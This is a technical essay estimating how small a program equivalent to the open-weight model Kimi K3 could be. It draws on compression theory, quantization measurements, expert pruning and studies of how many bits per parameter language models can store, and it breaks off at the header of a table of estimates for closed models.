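# Estimating how large a program equivalent to a frontier language model would be

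## What counts as a program equivalent to a language model

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of it. The models behind chatbots do this with a neural network, which is a fixed series of simple arithmetic steps, mostly multiplying and adding, applied to a very large table of numbers. Training sets these numbers, called parameters or weights. They take up nearly all of the program's space, and nobody can read them. How long would the program have to be if we replaced them with something shorter, or with something a person could follow?

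A language model always has at least one equivalent program, which consists of code for its arithmetic and the numbers that code uses, called weights. In *A ChatGPT clone, in 3000 bytes of C, backed by GPT-2*, Carlini (2023) wrote this code for GPT-2, a model from 2019. About 1,000 bytes multiply and add matrices. Another 600 lay out the transformer, the network design that most current language models use, and most of the rest loads files and splits text into pieces. Carlini remarks that the code has essentially everything needed to run a state-of-the-art network except the weights, which are in a separate file. The largest GPT-2 has about 1.6 billion weights. At 32 bits each, they take up 6.4 gigabytes, about two million times the size of the code.

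Adrian Cable later reduced the code to 1,750 bytes for an obfuscated C contest. His program runs Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, after a download of about 7 gigabytes. The code is such a small part of the total that any substantial saving has to come from the constants, and there are now far more of them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, and its weights are open for anyone to download. It is a convenient common case for comparing estimates.

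### Prediction, loss and divergence

The smallest complete example is probably Karpathy's *microgpt*, published in February 2026. Its 200 lines of Python train a tiny model on 32,000 first names and then run it. The model's tokens, the units it reads and writes, are the 26 letters plus a marker for the start and end of a name. (Larger models use pieces of words.) At each step the program combines the letters so far with its 4,192 parameters and produces 27 probabilities, one for each token that could come next. To write a new name, it draws a token from these probabilities, appends it and repeats.

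Training uses cross-entropy loss to measure how bad a prediction was. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. It is zero for a probability of 1, one bit for one half, and about ten bits for one in a thousand. A model that gives 27 tokens equal probability has a loss of log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits per token. Over 1,000 training steps, the loss of Karpathy's model falls to about 3.4 bits per token (2.37 in natural-logarithm units, or nats).

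A model's score in bits is also roughly the size to which it could compress the text. Arithmetic coding turns any model's probabilities into a lossless compressor that uses close to −log₂ p bits for a token of probability p. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) used this method to compare 80 models on text published in July 2026. Gemma-4-31B, with 31 billion parameters, would shrink that text to 6.0% of its original size on average, and a model with half a billion parameters would shrink it to 9.9%.

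These figures leave out the space taken up by the parameters, which are needed for decompression. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) notes that, strictly, they belong in the total. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, write that total as |H| + |D:H|, the bits for the model plus the bits for the data given the model. At two bytes a parameter, Gemma-4-31B takes up about 63 gigabytes. Since it saves 94% of whatever it compresses, it would have to compress about 67 gigabytes of text before the savings matched its own size. The size of an equivalent program concerns only |H|, and specifically how few bits can specify the predictor, regardless of the text it is later used on.

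The KL divergence measures how much the predictions of a copy Q differ from those of an original P. It is the sum, over all possible next tokens x, of P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)), which is the average number of extra bits per token needed to encode text drawn from P with a code built for Q. Suppose the original gives two tokens 50% each and the copy gives them 75% and 25%. Encoding the original's text takes 1 bit per token with the original's probabilities and about 1.21 with the copy's, so the divergence is about 0.21 bits. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

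### The shortest program, and why nobody can compute it

An object's description length is the number of bits needed to write it down so that a fixed decoder can rebuild it. Parameter count is a poor substitute because, as Abudy and colleagues note, a network could in principle store an entire corpus in the digits of a single weight.

Kolmogorov complexity is the theoretical minimum description length. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (Shen, 2015) defines the complexity of a string x, for a decoder U, as the length of the shortest string y such that U(y) = x. If U runs programs, this is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A language model's input has a maximum length, so one could in principle, though not in practice, list every possible input with the probabilities the model outputs for it. The length of the shortest program equivalent to the model is, to within a constant, the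 Kolmogorov complexity of that list.

The program's size depends on the programming language, though less than one might expect. A program that is short in language V is nearly as short in language U, because an interpreter for V, written in U, can be put in front of it. Shen compares this to a self-extracting archive, a compressed file sent together with the program that unpacks it. The interpreter is the same length whatever follows it, and a few megabytes hardly matter when the program contains gigabytes of constants.

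However, the theorem puts no limit on the size of the constant, so someone could design a language with a built-in command that means "run GPT-2". In that language the equivalent program is one word long, but the interpreter contains the model's gigabytes of data. Estimates are therefore only meaningful for an ordinary interpreter, chosen without reference to the model.

No procedure can compute the minimum in general. Suppose a routine existed that returned the complexity of any string. A few more lines of code could use it to search through all strings and print the first with a complexity above a trillion bits. The routine and those lines would together be a program far shorter than a trillion bits that prints the string, which contradicts the string's complexity being above a trillion bits.

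One can approach the minimum from above by running every short program for a limited time, keeping the shortest that prints x, then repeating with a higher time limit. The shortest length found never increases and eventually reaches the true value, but nobody will know when it has. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) shows that there is no guarantee of how close the approximation is at any stage. Every working compressor proves an upper bound, because if a compressed file and its decoder reproduce the model, the shortest program is at most as long as the two together. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the general point that an explicit program always gives an upper bound, but one cannot in general certify that it is the best.

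Lower bounds are much harder to prove. Shen gives a theorem, due to Gregory Chaitin, that no sound formal theory can prove a statement of the form "the complexity of x is greater than n" once n exceeds some limit. Shen roughly estimates that this limit is at most 100,000 bits (12.5 kilobytes) for most natural choices of theory and decoder. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity far above this, yet neither formal arithmetic nor set theory can prove it of that particular record. The same limit applies to a file of weights, so nobody should expect a strict proof that a given frontier model needs more than a few kilobytes, even though it would be absurd to believe that a few kilobytes are enough.

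A counting argument gets around this. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ strings shorter than n − k bits, so they can describe fewer than one in 2ᵏ of the strings that are n bits long. The chance that a random string can be shortened by more than 7 bits is therefore less than 1%, apart from a constant for the decoder. If a training set contained a million random bits and the finished model can reproduce them, any program with the same outputs must produce them too. With overwhelming probability, that program is about a million bits long or longer. This argument requires knowing how the content was produced, which inspecting the weights could not establish. It applies only partly to real knowledge, because a telephone number is close to random but a multiplication table follows from a short rule. A lower bound for a real model is therefore an estimate of how much unguessable content the model can be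 shown to reproduce.

### Three standards of equivalence

The strictest standard is identical outputs, meaning that the program gives the same probabilities as the model on every possible input, including nonsense that no user will ever type. The program must therefore reproduce every accident of training. The standard is still slightly looser than reproducing the weights file. Karpathy's model, for example, has a layer of 64 interchangeable units, and reordering them leaves the predictions unchanged apart from rounding. There are 64! possible orders, so the order accounts for about 296 of the file's 134,144 bits (at 32 bits per parameter), which the program doesn't need to reproduce.

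A second standard allows the program's predictions to differ from the model's by up to a set KL divergence, averaged over a chosen body of text. Both the limit and the text need to be stated, because a program that closely matches the model on English prose may be far off on Hungarian or computer code.

Abudy and colleagues give an example small enough to count in single bits. The task is to predict the next symbol in strings of round and square brackets that must close in the right order, such as ([()])[]. They start from a network that matches the true probabilities exactly. Describing its units, connections and weights, with each weight written as a fraction, takes 579 bits. They then use a search program to alter the network, scoring each candidate by the bits needed to encode the network plus those needed for the training data. The resulting network takes 327 bits, 44% fewer than the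 original, and its loss on test strings is 2.0% above the best possible. Because the original matches the true probabilities, this excess loss is the KL divergence between the two networks' predictions, apart from error due to the limited test set.

Some of that saving may come from unnecessary bits in the original, since 579 bits is only an upper bound on what an exact solution needs. On another task, nested sums, the same search cut a hand-built exact network from 967 bits to 431 without doing worse on the test.

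The third standard requires only equal benchmark scores. Most benchmarks check the model's chosen answer, not the probabilities behind it, and Abudy and colleagues warn that a network can pick the right next symbol every time while misrepresenting the distribution. For example, a language might consist of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, where each further a has a fixed probability. A program that reproduces the distribution exactly has to store that probability in full, but a program judged on its top choice only has to store one bit, for whether the probability is above or below a half.

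Taken to the extreme, this standard would count a stored answer key as equivalent to a language model. MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, has about 14,000 questions with four options each, so its complete answer key fits into 28,000 bits, or 3.5 kilobytes. Equal scores are evidence of equivalence only on questions that the program's builder could not have seen. Tan and colleagues find that models which compress technical text better also tend to score higher on MMLU, so the second and third standards roughly agree for ordinary trained models, but this is little evidence that they would agree for a program built to be short.

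### Short programs and readable ones

Compressing a file makes it shorter but illegible. Cable jokes that language models are "already maximally incomprehensible", so obfuscating the code could not make matters worse and one may as well aim purely for size.

Theory supports the same conclusion. The shortest program for anything must look like random bits. If it had a pattern, one could compress it and add a small decoder to get a shorter program, which is impossible beyond a constant. Readable code is full of patterns, such as descriptive names, repeated idioms, comments, and similar cases laid out alike. A readable equivalent of a language model would therefore have to be longer than the shortest one, but we can't determine from the theory by what factor. There is also no agreed unit of readability. A workable test is whether a person can look at one part of the program, tell what it does,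 and predict what would happen if it changed.

Large bodies of human-written code give a sense of scale. The technology blogger sk, in *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, measured a development version of the Linux kernel in June 2026. One counting tool found 42.6 million lines in 1.596 gigabytes, or 37.5 bytes a line. At a rounded 40 bytes a line, a gigabyte holds 25 million lines. The kernel's largest driver, for AMD graphics chips, accounts for about 6.35 million lines, and a good part of that is generated tables rather than handwritten code.

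Google's repository is far bigger. *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* reports about two billion lines in nine million source files, or about 80 gigabytes at 40 bytes a line. That count is from January 2015, when the codebase was growing exponentially, so the repository is probably much larger now.

Both are software in the usual sense, but most of what a language model stores is presumably closer to knowledge. The nearest human-written counterpart to that is Cyc, a four-decade project to write down common sense as statements in formal logic. Its developer's brochure, Cyc (2021), reports more than 25 million rules and assertions about 1.5 million concepts. One example in the brochure, on how narrowing a pipe raises the pressure upstream, takes about 165 bytes. If that length were typical, all the rules and assertions would take about 4 gigabytes; if each were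 a single 40-byte line, they would take 1 gigabyte. A person can read any one of these assertions, and the system can list every rule behind a conclusion. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023) puts the labor at 2,000 person-years, or roughly 12,500 assertions per person per year. Cyc does not predict text, so it is not equivalent to a language model by any of the three standards.

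## The weights file of Kimi K3 as an upper limit

The first upper limit on the length of a program equivalent to Kimi K3 is the size of the model's weights file plus a comparatively tiny amount of code. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, released the weights in late July 2026. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives their size on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as 1.56 terabytes. Shrinking the file without changing the model lowers the limit, and it can be lowered further if some change to the model is acceptable.

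### What is in the file

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in 93 layers, a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens and a width of 7,168, meaning that each token passes between layers as a list of 7,168 numbers. One layer is ordinary, so every token uses all its weights. The other 92 are mixtures of experts. Each has 896 small networks, called experts, a router that picks 16 of them for each token, and two more experts that process every token. As a result, the model uses only 104 billion parameters, less than 4% of the total, to predict any one token.

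The 104 billion figure determines how much computation a prediction takes. The program's length must include every expert, even those that rarely run, because the next token may go to a different 16. Some of K3's experts run very rarely. qtum's *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a set of compressed copies with detailed notes, reports how often the router called each expert over 238 passages of 512 tokens. In layer 40, the busiest expert handled 57,948 tokens, nearly half of them, and the least busy handled 52. An even spread would have been about 2,200 each.

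The experts make up nearly the whole file. Each consists of three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072 weights, for a total of 33 million weights. Multiplying 33 million × 896 × 92 gives 2.72 trillion weights.

At 16 bits per weight, 2.8 trillion parameters would take 5.6 terabytes. K3 takes far less because Moonshot trained it to work with 4-bit weights. Throughout fine-tuning, Moonshot rounded the experts' weights as they would be rounded in the released model, so that training could compensate. The format is MXFP4. ZeroEntropy's *MXFP4* explains that each block of 32 weights shares one 8-bit scale, and each weight has 4 bits of its own: one for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction. That is 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per weight, or 1.49 terabytes for 2.8 trillion weights.

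The download is about 70 gigabytes larger than this because not everything in it is 4-bit. A user on the discussion page of Moonshot AI's official repository, *Kimi-K3*, quotes the technical report's explanation that only the experts' weights are in MXFP4, while the attention layers, routers and shared experts keep a higher precision. This is consistent with an inventory of all 249,694 weight tensors in vessl's *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8*, a re-encoded copy of the model, where 247,296 tensors, exactly 3 × 896 × 92, are 4-bit. At 4.25 bits per weight, the experts take 1,447 gigabytes. qtum measured a lossless copy at 1,561 gigabytes, which leaves about 115 gigabytes for everything else, enough for 57 billion weights at 16 bits. This brings the total to 2.78 trillion parameters, in line with the model card.

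At 40 bytes a line, 1.56 terabytes is 39 billion lines, about 900 times as many as in the Linux kernel and 20 times as many as in Google's repository as of 2015.

### Storing the same weights in fewer bits

The safest way to shrink the file is entropy coding, which gives common weight values short codes and rare values long ones. The lowest possible average code length is the entropy of the weights. A decoder recovers every weight exactly, so the compressed model still meets the standard of identical outputs.

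Lossless compression works well on 16-bit weights. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) introduced DFloat11, a format that shrinks models by 30% with bit-for-bit identical outputs. Nearly all the wasted space is in the exponent, the part of a number that records its rough magnitude. The exponent has 8 bits but carries only about 2.6 bits of information, because trained weights cluster in a narrow range of magnitudes.

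K3's experts have no such waste, because a weight in a low-bit format no longer has an 8-bit exponent to compress (*Transforms for LLM Quantization*, 2026). Finn's *In search of wasted bits* measured the entropy of many released models and found about 10.6 bits of information in a 16-bit weight and 6.5 in an 8-bit one. The 4-bit formats with shared scales, including MXFP4, already use about 93% of their bits. K3 was not among the models measured, but if its weights are typical, its experts would shrink from 1,447 to about 1,346 gigabytes and the remaining 16-bit weights from 115 to about 76. The exact program would then be 1.42 terabytes, or about 36 billion lines, which is 9% smaller than the download.

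*Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger saving, finding that 4-bit weights can contain as little as 0.6 to 1 bit of information. If K3's did, the file would shrink to a few hundred gigabytes. But those figures come from plain 4-bit versions of older models, without a scale for each small group of weights, in which a few values account for most of the weights. Such crude rounding discards information before compression starts, so the compression is lossless only relative to the rounded copy. For 4-bit and 8-bit formats with group scales, the same team found that files were only 1.1 to 1.3 times as large as their entropy, which is close to Finn's result.

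Eliminating the information in the order of interchangeable units would also reduce the size only slightly. Each expert has 3,072 of these units, and their order accounts for at most log₂(3072!) bits, or about 31,000. Over all the experts, this comes to 0.3 gigabytes.

### Rounding the weights further

Shrinking the file much below 1.4 terabytes requires changing the weights, so the outputs would no longer be identical. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, look for the point at which the change becomes noticeable. To compare two models, they take the smaller of the two probabilities the models give each possible next token, then add these up. If the original gives two tokens 50% each and the copy gives them 75% and 25%, the sum is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. This is how often the two models would produce the same token if their random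 draws were coordinated as well as possible.

Helcig and colleagues' method needed 5 to 6 bits per parameter to reach an average of 0.99, but as few as 3.3 to keep benchmark scores within the variation between repeated runs. For these models, closely matching predictions therefore took about two more bits per parameter than matching scores. Neither figure transfers directly to K3. Helcig and colleagues started from models with 16-bit weights, whereas K3 was trained to work with 4.25 bits and probably has less room for further compression. At 3.3 bits, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take 1.16 terabytes, but that is an optimistic estimate for their method.

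The measurements on K3 itself come from *Kimi K3*, the documentation for a series of compressed copies made by Unsloth, a company that makes tools for running models. In the table below, perplexity is 2 to the power of the loss in bits, so a perplexity of 2 means a loss of one bit per token. Unsloth doesn't give a unit for KL divergence, but its figures closely match the rise in loss measured in nats, so they are assumed to be in nats and converted to bits in the table.

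| File size (GB) | Bits per parameter | Perplexity | KL divergence (bits per token) | Same top choice as K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,560 (lossless) | 4.5 | 1.46 | 0 | 100% |
| 861 | 2.5 | 1.74 | 0.26 | 90.4% |
| 711 | 2.0 | 2.13 | 0.55 | 84.1% |
| 649 | 1.9 | 2.36 | 0.69 | 81.2% |
| 594 | 1.7 | 2.58 | 0.81 | 78.9% |

The 861-gigabyte copy, 21.5 billion lines long, would count as equivalent only under a loose tolerance. Its top choice differs from K3's on one token in ten, and its divergence is more than forty times what Helcig and colleagues measured for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at 5.6 bits. Unsloth still calls the smallest copy in the table "surprisingly usable".

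The texts used for such tests are also a problem. qtum ran K3 on about 6,000 tokens of WikiText-2, a standard sample of Wikipedia articles, and found a perplexity of 1.35 for the lossless copy, or 0.43 bits per token. That is implausibly low for unfamiliar prose. Gemma-4-31B compresses newly published text to 6.0% of its size, which is about 2 bits per token at four bytes a token. K3's much larger size may explain part of the gap, but K3 has very probably also memorized much of this Wikipedia text, so the test partly measures how well memorized passages survive rounding. Rounding might do more or less damage on new text. The choice of text clearly matters, since Unsloth's 594-gigabyte file adds 0.82 bits per token to the loss in Unsloth's own test and only 0.48 in qtum's.

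File size alone is a poor guide to the damage. Unsloth, which has an interest in the comparison, reports that another group's 619-gigabyte copy of K3 has a perplexity of 55, against 2.6 for its own smaller file. The damage also depends heavily on which weights keep their precision and on the text used to choose them. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* was made without any such text. It averages 2.5 bits per expert weight and takes up 965 gigabytes. QuantTrio reports only how far the rounded weights are from the originals, with a normalized error of 0.45 in the 2-bit layers. Without a test of the model's behavior, the copy has not yet been shown to meet any standard of equivalence.

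Rounding can also be combined with entropy coding. *Float8@2bits* (2026) adjusts the rounding to lower the entropy of the rounded weights, then gives the common values short codes. This can reduce the average to about 2 bits per weight while storing unusual weights more precisely than a fixed 2-bit format would allow.

Equal benchmark scores are the easiest standard to meet, partly because benchmarks are noisy. After vessl converted K3's experts to a different 4-bit format, which saves little space, the model scored within two standard errors of Moonshot's published results on all four benchmarks vessl ran. On one of them, AA-LCR, which has 100 questions, two standard errors is 7.7 points, so a copy that scored seven points lower would also have passed.

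Below about 1.6 bits per weight, rounding a finished model seems to fail altogether. qtum tried a format that keeps only the sign of each weight, plus one scale for every 128 weights, which takes 1.125 bits per weight. The file shrank to 501 gigabytes, but the perplexity rose to about 500,000. A program that gave all 160,000 tokens equal probability would do better, with a perplexity of 160,000. qtum notes that such formats are meant for models trained with very few bits from the start, such as BitNet. Training can plausibly reach fewer bits per weight than later rounding, since Finn found that the weights of 4-bit models had adapted to their format, with a narrower spread of magnitudes than in other models. At 1.125 bits each, 2.8 trillion weights would fit into 394 gigabytes. But a network trained that way would be a new model with its own outputs, so it would give a limit for K3 only if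 someone trained it to imitate K3 and measured the remaining divergence.

### Removing experts

Deleting the experts that do very little would shorten the program. qtum scored each expert by the total squared activity passing through it on a calibration text, then removed the 64 lowest-scoring of the 896 experts in every layer. The median layer lost 0.6% of this activity and the worst lost 2.0%. In a copy that stored the experts at about 1.6 bits per weight, this cut the file from 580 to 540 gigabytes, or 13.5 billion lines. Perplexity rose from 1.92 to 1.96.

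The difference is 0.65 standard errors, and qtum concludes that removing the experts did no measurable harm. But the test was small, and its results are also compatible with a rise in perplexity of up to about 0.18, or 0.13 bits per token. A token-by-token comparison would have been more sensitive, since both copies processed the same passages.

The choice of text is a bigger concern. The calibration text was 35% code, 30% English and 25% Chinese, and the English came from WikiText-2, the same collection as the test. An expert that looks idle on this mixture may still matter for Hungarian or organic chemistry. qtum warns that in such a model underrepresented content "gets silently sacrificed during calibration". The test therefore shows only that the pruned copy is equivalent, on similar text, to the copy it was cut from. Compared with K3 itself, the pruned copy loses about 0.55 bits per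 token, nearly all of it from the rounding.

### How much a loss tolerance can save

Each of these lossy results pairs a file size with a rise in loss. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) use this relationship to measure how much a network has learned. They compress the network until its loss has risen by a fixed tolerance ε, and take the number of bits still needed as a measure of its complexity. A network that has learned a simple general rule should still work after coarse rounding, unlike one that has used all its capacity to memorize.

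A rough description of a network's weights is enough if a large region of weight settings gives nearly the same loss. Let V be the volume of all allowed settings of the d weights, and V(ε) the volume of those whose loss is within ε of the trained network's. The description then takes about log₂(V/V(ε)) bits. In the textbook case, the loss rises quadratically in every direction, so each weight must be within roughly √ε of its best value. V(ε) then shrinks in proportion to ε^(d/2), and the description needs about (d/2) log₂(1/ε) bits, plus a constant.

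Neural networks violate the textbook assumption because some changes to their weights leave the predictions unchanged. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for such models, shows that the volume instead shrinks roughly as ε^λ. The exponent λ, called the learning coefficient, is smaller than d/2 for these networks, and the description needs about λ log₂(1/ε) bits. For a model with two weights and ε = 1/1024, the textbook case requires 10 bits. If one weight has no effect, λ falls from 1 to 1/2 and 5 bits are enough. In a more degenerate example from the paper, λ is 1/4 and the description takes 2.5 bits.

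Urdshals and colleagues prove a corresponding result for data. In the classical theory, describing a model well enough to encode n samples takes about (d/2) log₂ n bits, but they show that a code exists that needs only about λ log₂ n. The classical count can be far too high. If K3's training set were ten trillion tokens (an assumed figure), log₂ n would be about 43, and the formula would give 21.6 bits per parameter, nearly five times what the released file uses. The proof assumes independent samples and a model that can represent their true source exactly, and it holds only for very large n. The result can't give a byte count for K3, but it explains why parameter count is the wrong starting point.

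Their experiments used models of up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, an open family with published checkpoints from throughout training. For each checkpoint, they rounded every weight to one of a set of evenly spaced values and found the smallest set that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. They estimated λ by moving the weights randomly near their trained values and recording how much the loss rose. The two measures were linearly related over a large range of training steps, with an R² of 0.98 (the fit excluded checkpoints outside that range). As training went on, λ rose and the models became harder to compress.

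This is good evidence that the two methods track the same property, at least in models of this size and for this kind of rounding. The absolute number of bits remains uncertain, because estimates of λ are sensitive to the settings of the random walk, and Urdshals and colleagues expect a gap between estimated and true values. Their tolerance is also loose. If it is in nats, as is usual for training loss, it equals 0.72 bits per token. Unsloth's 649-gigabyte copy of K3 would fall just within that limit, but its 594-gigabyte copy would not.

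### Why the limit is weak

The length of the weights file depends mainly on decisions Moonshot made before training. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, at 4.25 bits per weight, the file is about 1.5 terabytes however much the model has learned. The Pythia checkpoint files likewise stayed the same size throughout training, while the number of bits the checkpoints needed kept rising.

A few kilobytes of code and a starting seed would reproduce all 2.8 trillion weights of an untrained K3 exactly, because the weights would come from a random number generator. Entropy coding would save only about a third of a 16-bit file of those weights, since it can use the fact that some values are more common than others but not the fact that a short program generated them. The saving would be about the same for a trained model, because the exponent carries about 2.5 bits of information in numbers drawn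 from a bell curve and about 2.6 bits in trained models.

Training adds content that no seed would reproduce, but the shortest program for the trained K3 may still be far smaller than 1.4 terabytes. An upper limit that doesn't grow with the number of parameters would have to be based on encoding something other than the individual weights, such as the training that produced them. How much of the file is in use is a separate question, and answering it requires measuring how much known content a network of a given size can store.

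## How much of that space holds information, and how much of it is facts

Researchers measure how much a network can store by training it on material that contains a known number of bits, then checking how much of that material it can reproduce. Three such measurements range from about 0.8 to 3.6 bits per parameter. At those rates, a model of K3's size could store 0.27 to 1.26 terabytes, while K3's weights file is 1.56 terabytes.

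### Training on random strings

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a string carries 704 bits. Because the tokens are random, no part of a string helps to predict the rest of it or any other string. If a model needs fewer than 11 bits per token to encode its training strings, the difference must be stored in its weights.

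When a model produces real text, we can't infer that it stored that text. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training passage that states the value of 2¹⁰⁰. A model that can multiply might produce that value without having stored it.

They measured storage as the dataset's true length, 704 bits per string, minus its length when compressed using the trained model's probabilities. The models stored small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total stored rose to a ceiling and stayed there. The ceiling was roughly proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored at most 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings.

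The estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. K3 has 140,000 times as many parameters as the largest of them. Individual models ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 bits per parameter with no consistent trend by size, which gives some reassurance about extrapolating to K3.

Going from 16-bit to 32-bit weights doubled the file size but raised the average amount of information stored only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. All these figures are lower bounds on what the networks could hold, because training may not find the best possible weights.

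### Lower figures for facts and labels

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual information language models store. They invented up to 20 million people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city, and wrote short biographies of them from sentence templates. Excluding the name, the details of each person contain 47.6 bits of information. The birth date accounts for 16 bits, since there are 67,200 possible dates, and the university accounts for about 8, since there are 300 to choose from. The working city adds nothing because it follows from the employer.

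The bit count covers only the names and facts, not the words around them. Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and none exceeded 2.3. When each fact appeared only 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. With some further training, the models could answer questions such as when a person was born, so they had not simply memorized the wording of the biographies they were trained on.

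*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports the lowest figure, 0.785 bits per parameter. The models learned a random label for each of several thousand random four-token inputs. Song and Ye counted only the label, at 6.85 bits per example, and not any information a model stored to tell the inputs apart.

Song and Ye's networks were also tiny, with about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, and the training settings discouraged memorization. Dropout randomly switched off a fifth of the units in parts of the network, and strong weight decay pulled every weight toward zero. These settings suited Song and Ye's study of when models move from memorizing to finding a general rule, but they make 0.785 a poor guide to what a large network can hold. Song and Ye say that their maxima are not upper limits for the architecture.

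The gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter is harder to explain. Morris and colleagues counted the information in every token, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's models also had to learn sentence patterns that didn't count toward their figure. This probably explains only a small part of the gap, because there were just 50 templates per attribute. Training length also differed. Morris and colleagues' models processed about two billion strings in each run, so each string in a set of 36,000 would have appeared about 57,000 times, compared with 1,000 times for each of Allen-Zhu and Li's facts. However, Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that longer training would raise their figure. Neither team ran the other's test, so the causes remain partly a guess.

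The table converts the rates to K3 by multiplying each by 2.8 trillion parameters and dividing by 8. This is extrapolation, not a measurement of K3.

| Measurement | Material | Bits per parameter | At K3's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.6 | 1.26 TB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts that appear 1,000 times | 2 | 0.70 TB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts that appear 100 times | 1 | 0.35 TB |
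| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 | 0.27 TB |

K3 is a mixture of experts, which may lower these numbers. Allen-Zhu and Li found that mixtures of 32 experts stored 1.3 times less information per parameter than ordinary networks, which would reduce 0.70 terabytes to 0.54. But K3 has 896 experts in each layer, far more than they tested.

K3's 4-bit weights are a bigger uncertainty. Rounding Allen-Zhu and Li's trained models to 8 bits did no harm, but rounding them to 4 bits cut the rate from 2 bits per weight to 0.7. K3 should do better because Moonshot trained it with the rounding in place. Still, to reach the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, K3 would have to use 85% of the 4.25 bits that each expert weight takes up, while their models had 16 or 32 bits per weight.

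### What a full network would imply about K3

Suppose someone trained a network of K3's size on random strings until it held 3.6 bits per parameter. By the counting argument, a program that reproduced those strings would almost certainly need about 1.26 terabytes. So if the rate holds at this scale, no compression method can shrink every network of this size much below that.

Capacity measurements show how much such networks can be made to store, but Moonshot trained K3 on ordinary material, and the measurements can't show how much of its capacity K3 uses. The figure of 1.26 terabytes is therefore a rough estimate of the most K3 could have absorbed from its training data, and the shortest equivalent program might be much smaller.

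Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment on real text, using web pages cut into 64-token passages with duplicates removed. A model may predict such a passage well simply because it has learned English. They therefore compared each model with a larger one trained on much more text, and counted a passage as memorized only to the extent that the smaller model encoded it in fewer bits. For example, if the larger model encodes a passage in 200 bits, a smaller model that encodes it in 150 has memorized 50 bits, and one that encodes it in 250 has memorized none.

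As Morris and colleagues added training text, memorization rose until the models were about full, then fell, while predictions of unseen text improved. They suggest that a network without room for every passage has to share information between passages, so it learns general patterns. With the largest training sets, the models could complete passages from training about as often as passages they had never processed. Unusual passages were exceptions. For example, a 20-million-parameter model trained mostly on English could reproduce an entire Japanese passage from a single token.

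General patterns take up space too, and this method doesn't measure how much. A model could be full of grammar, arithmetic and programming idioms while having memorized hardly any passages. So a drop in memorization isn't evidence that the network has empty space.

K3 probably has more room for memorization, relative to its training data, than most models. Morris and colleagues mention a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which at 3.6 bits per parameter could hold one bit for every 520 tokens. If K3 was trained on ten trillion tokens, as assumed earlier, it could hold about one bit per token, while a good model needs only about two bits per token to encode new text. K3 probably did not come close to memorizing that much, because training on ordinary text repeats most passages a few times at most.

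Repetition matters for facts as well. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with junk, using seven junk tokens for every useful one. For facts that appeared 100 times, the junk reduced capacity by a factor of 20. Even with 1,000 appearances, capacity with junk was lower by a factor of 1.3 than with 100 appearances and no junk. Putting a marker in front of the useful text, much as a web page comes with its site's name, shrank the loss at 100 appearances from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. K3 could therefore hold 0.70 terabytes of facts only if nearly all of them had appeared at least a thousand times in training. That is plausible for facts about capital cities but not for facts about minor novelists.

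### Measuring models by the obscure facts they know

The alternative is to question models trained in the ordinary way. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li (not the Li who is Allen-Zhu's coauthor) asked 201 models 1,400 factual questions. Many are about when an institution was founded or what a little-known computer scientist works on. If a model stores at most a few bits per parameter, one that knows more facts must have more parameters, so the score can be used to estimate a model's size when its developer keeps it secret.

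The questions fall into seven tiers of 200, according to which of six reference models answer them correctly. The models increase in size from half a billion parameters up to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. The seventh tier contains the questions that all six models got wrong. A model's score is its average share of correct answers across the tiers, excluding 89 ambiguous or faulty questions.

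Li calibrated the method on 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rise by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, and a straight-line fit against the logarithm of size has an R² of 0.910. When Li left out one model at a time and predicted its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.5. The 90% band is about a factor of 3.2 in either direction.

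For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score better than the parameters active for each token, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. This suggests that rarely used experts hold facts, so removing K3's least active experts may not be harmless. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) caution in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* that the difference is partly an artifact, because these models' active parameter counts all fall within a narrow range.

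Here are some of Li's estimates for closed models:

| Model | Score | Estimated parameters | 90% band |
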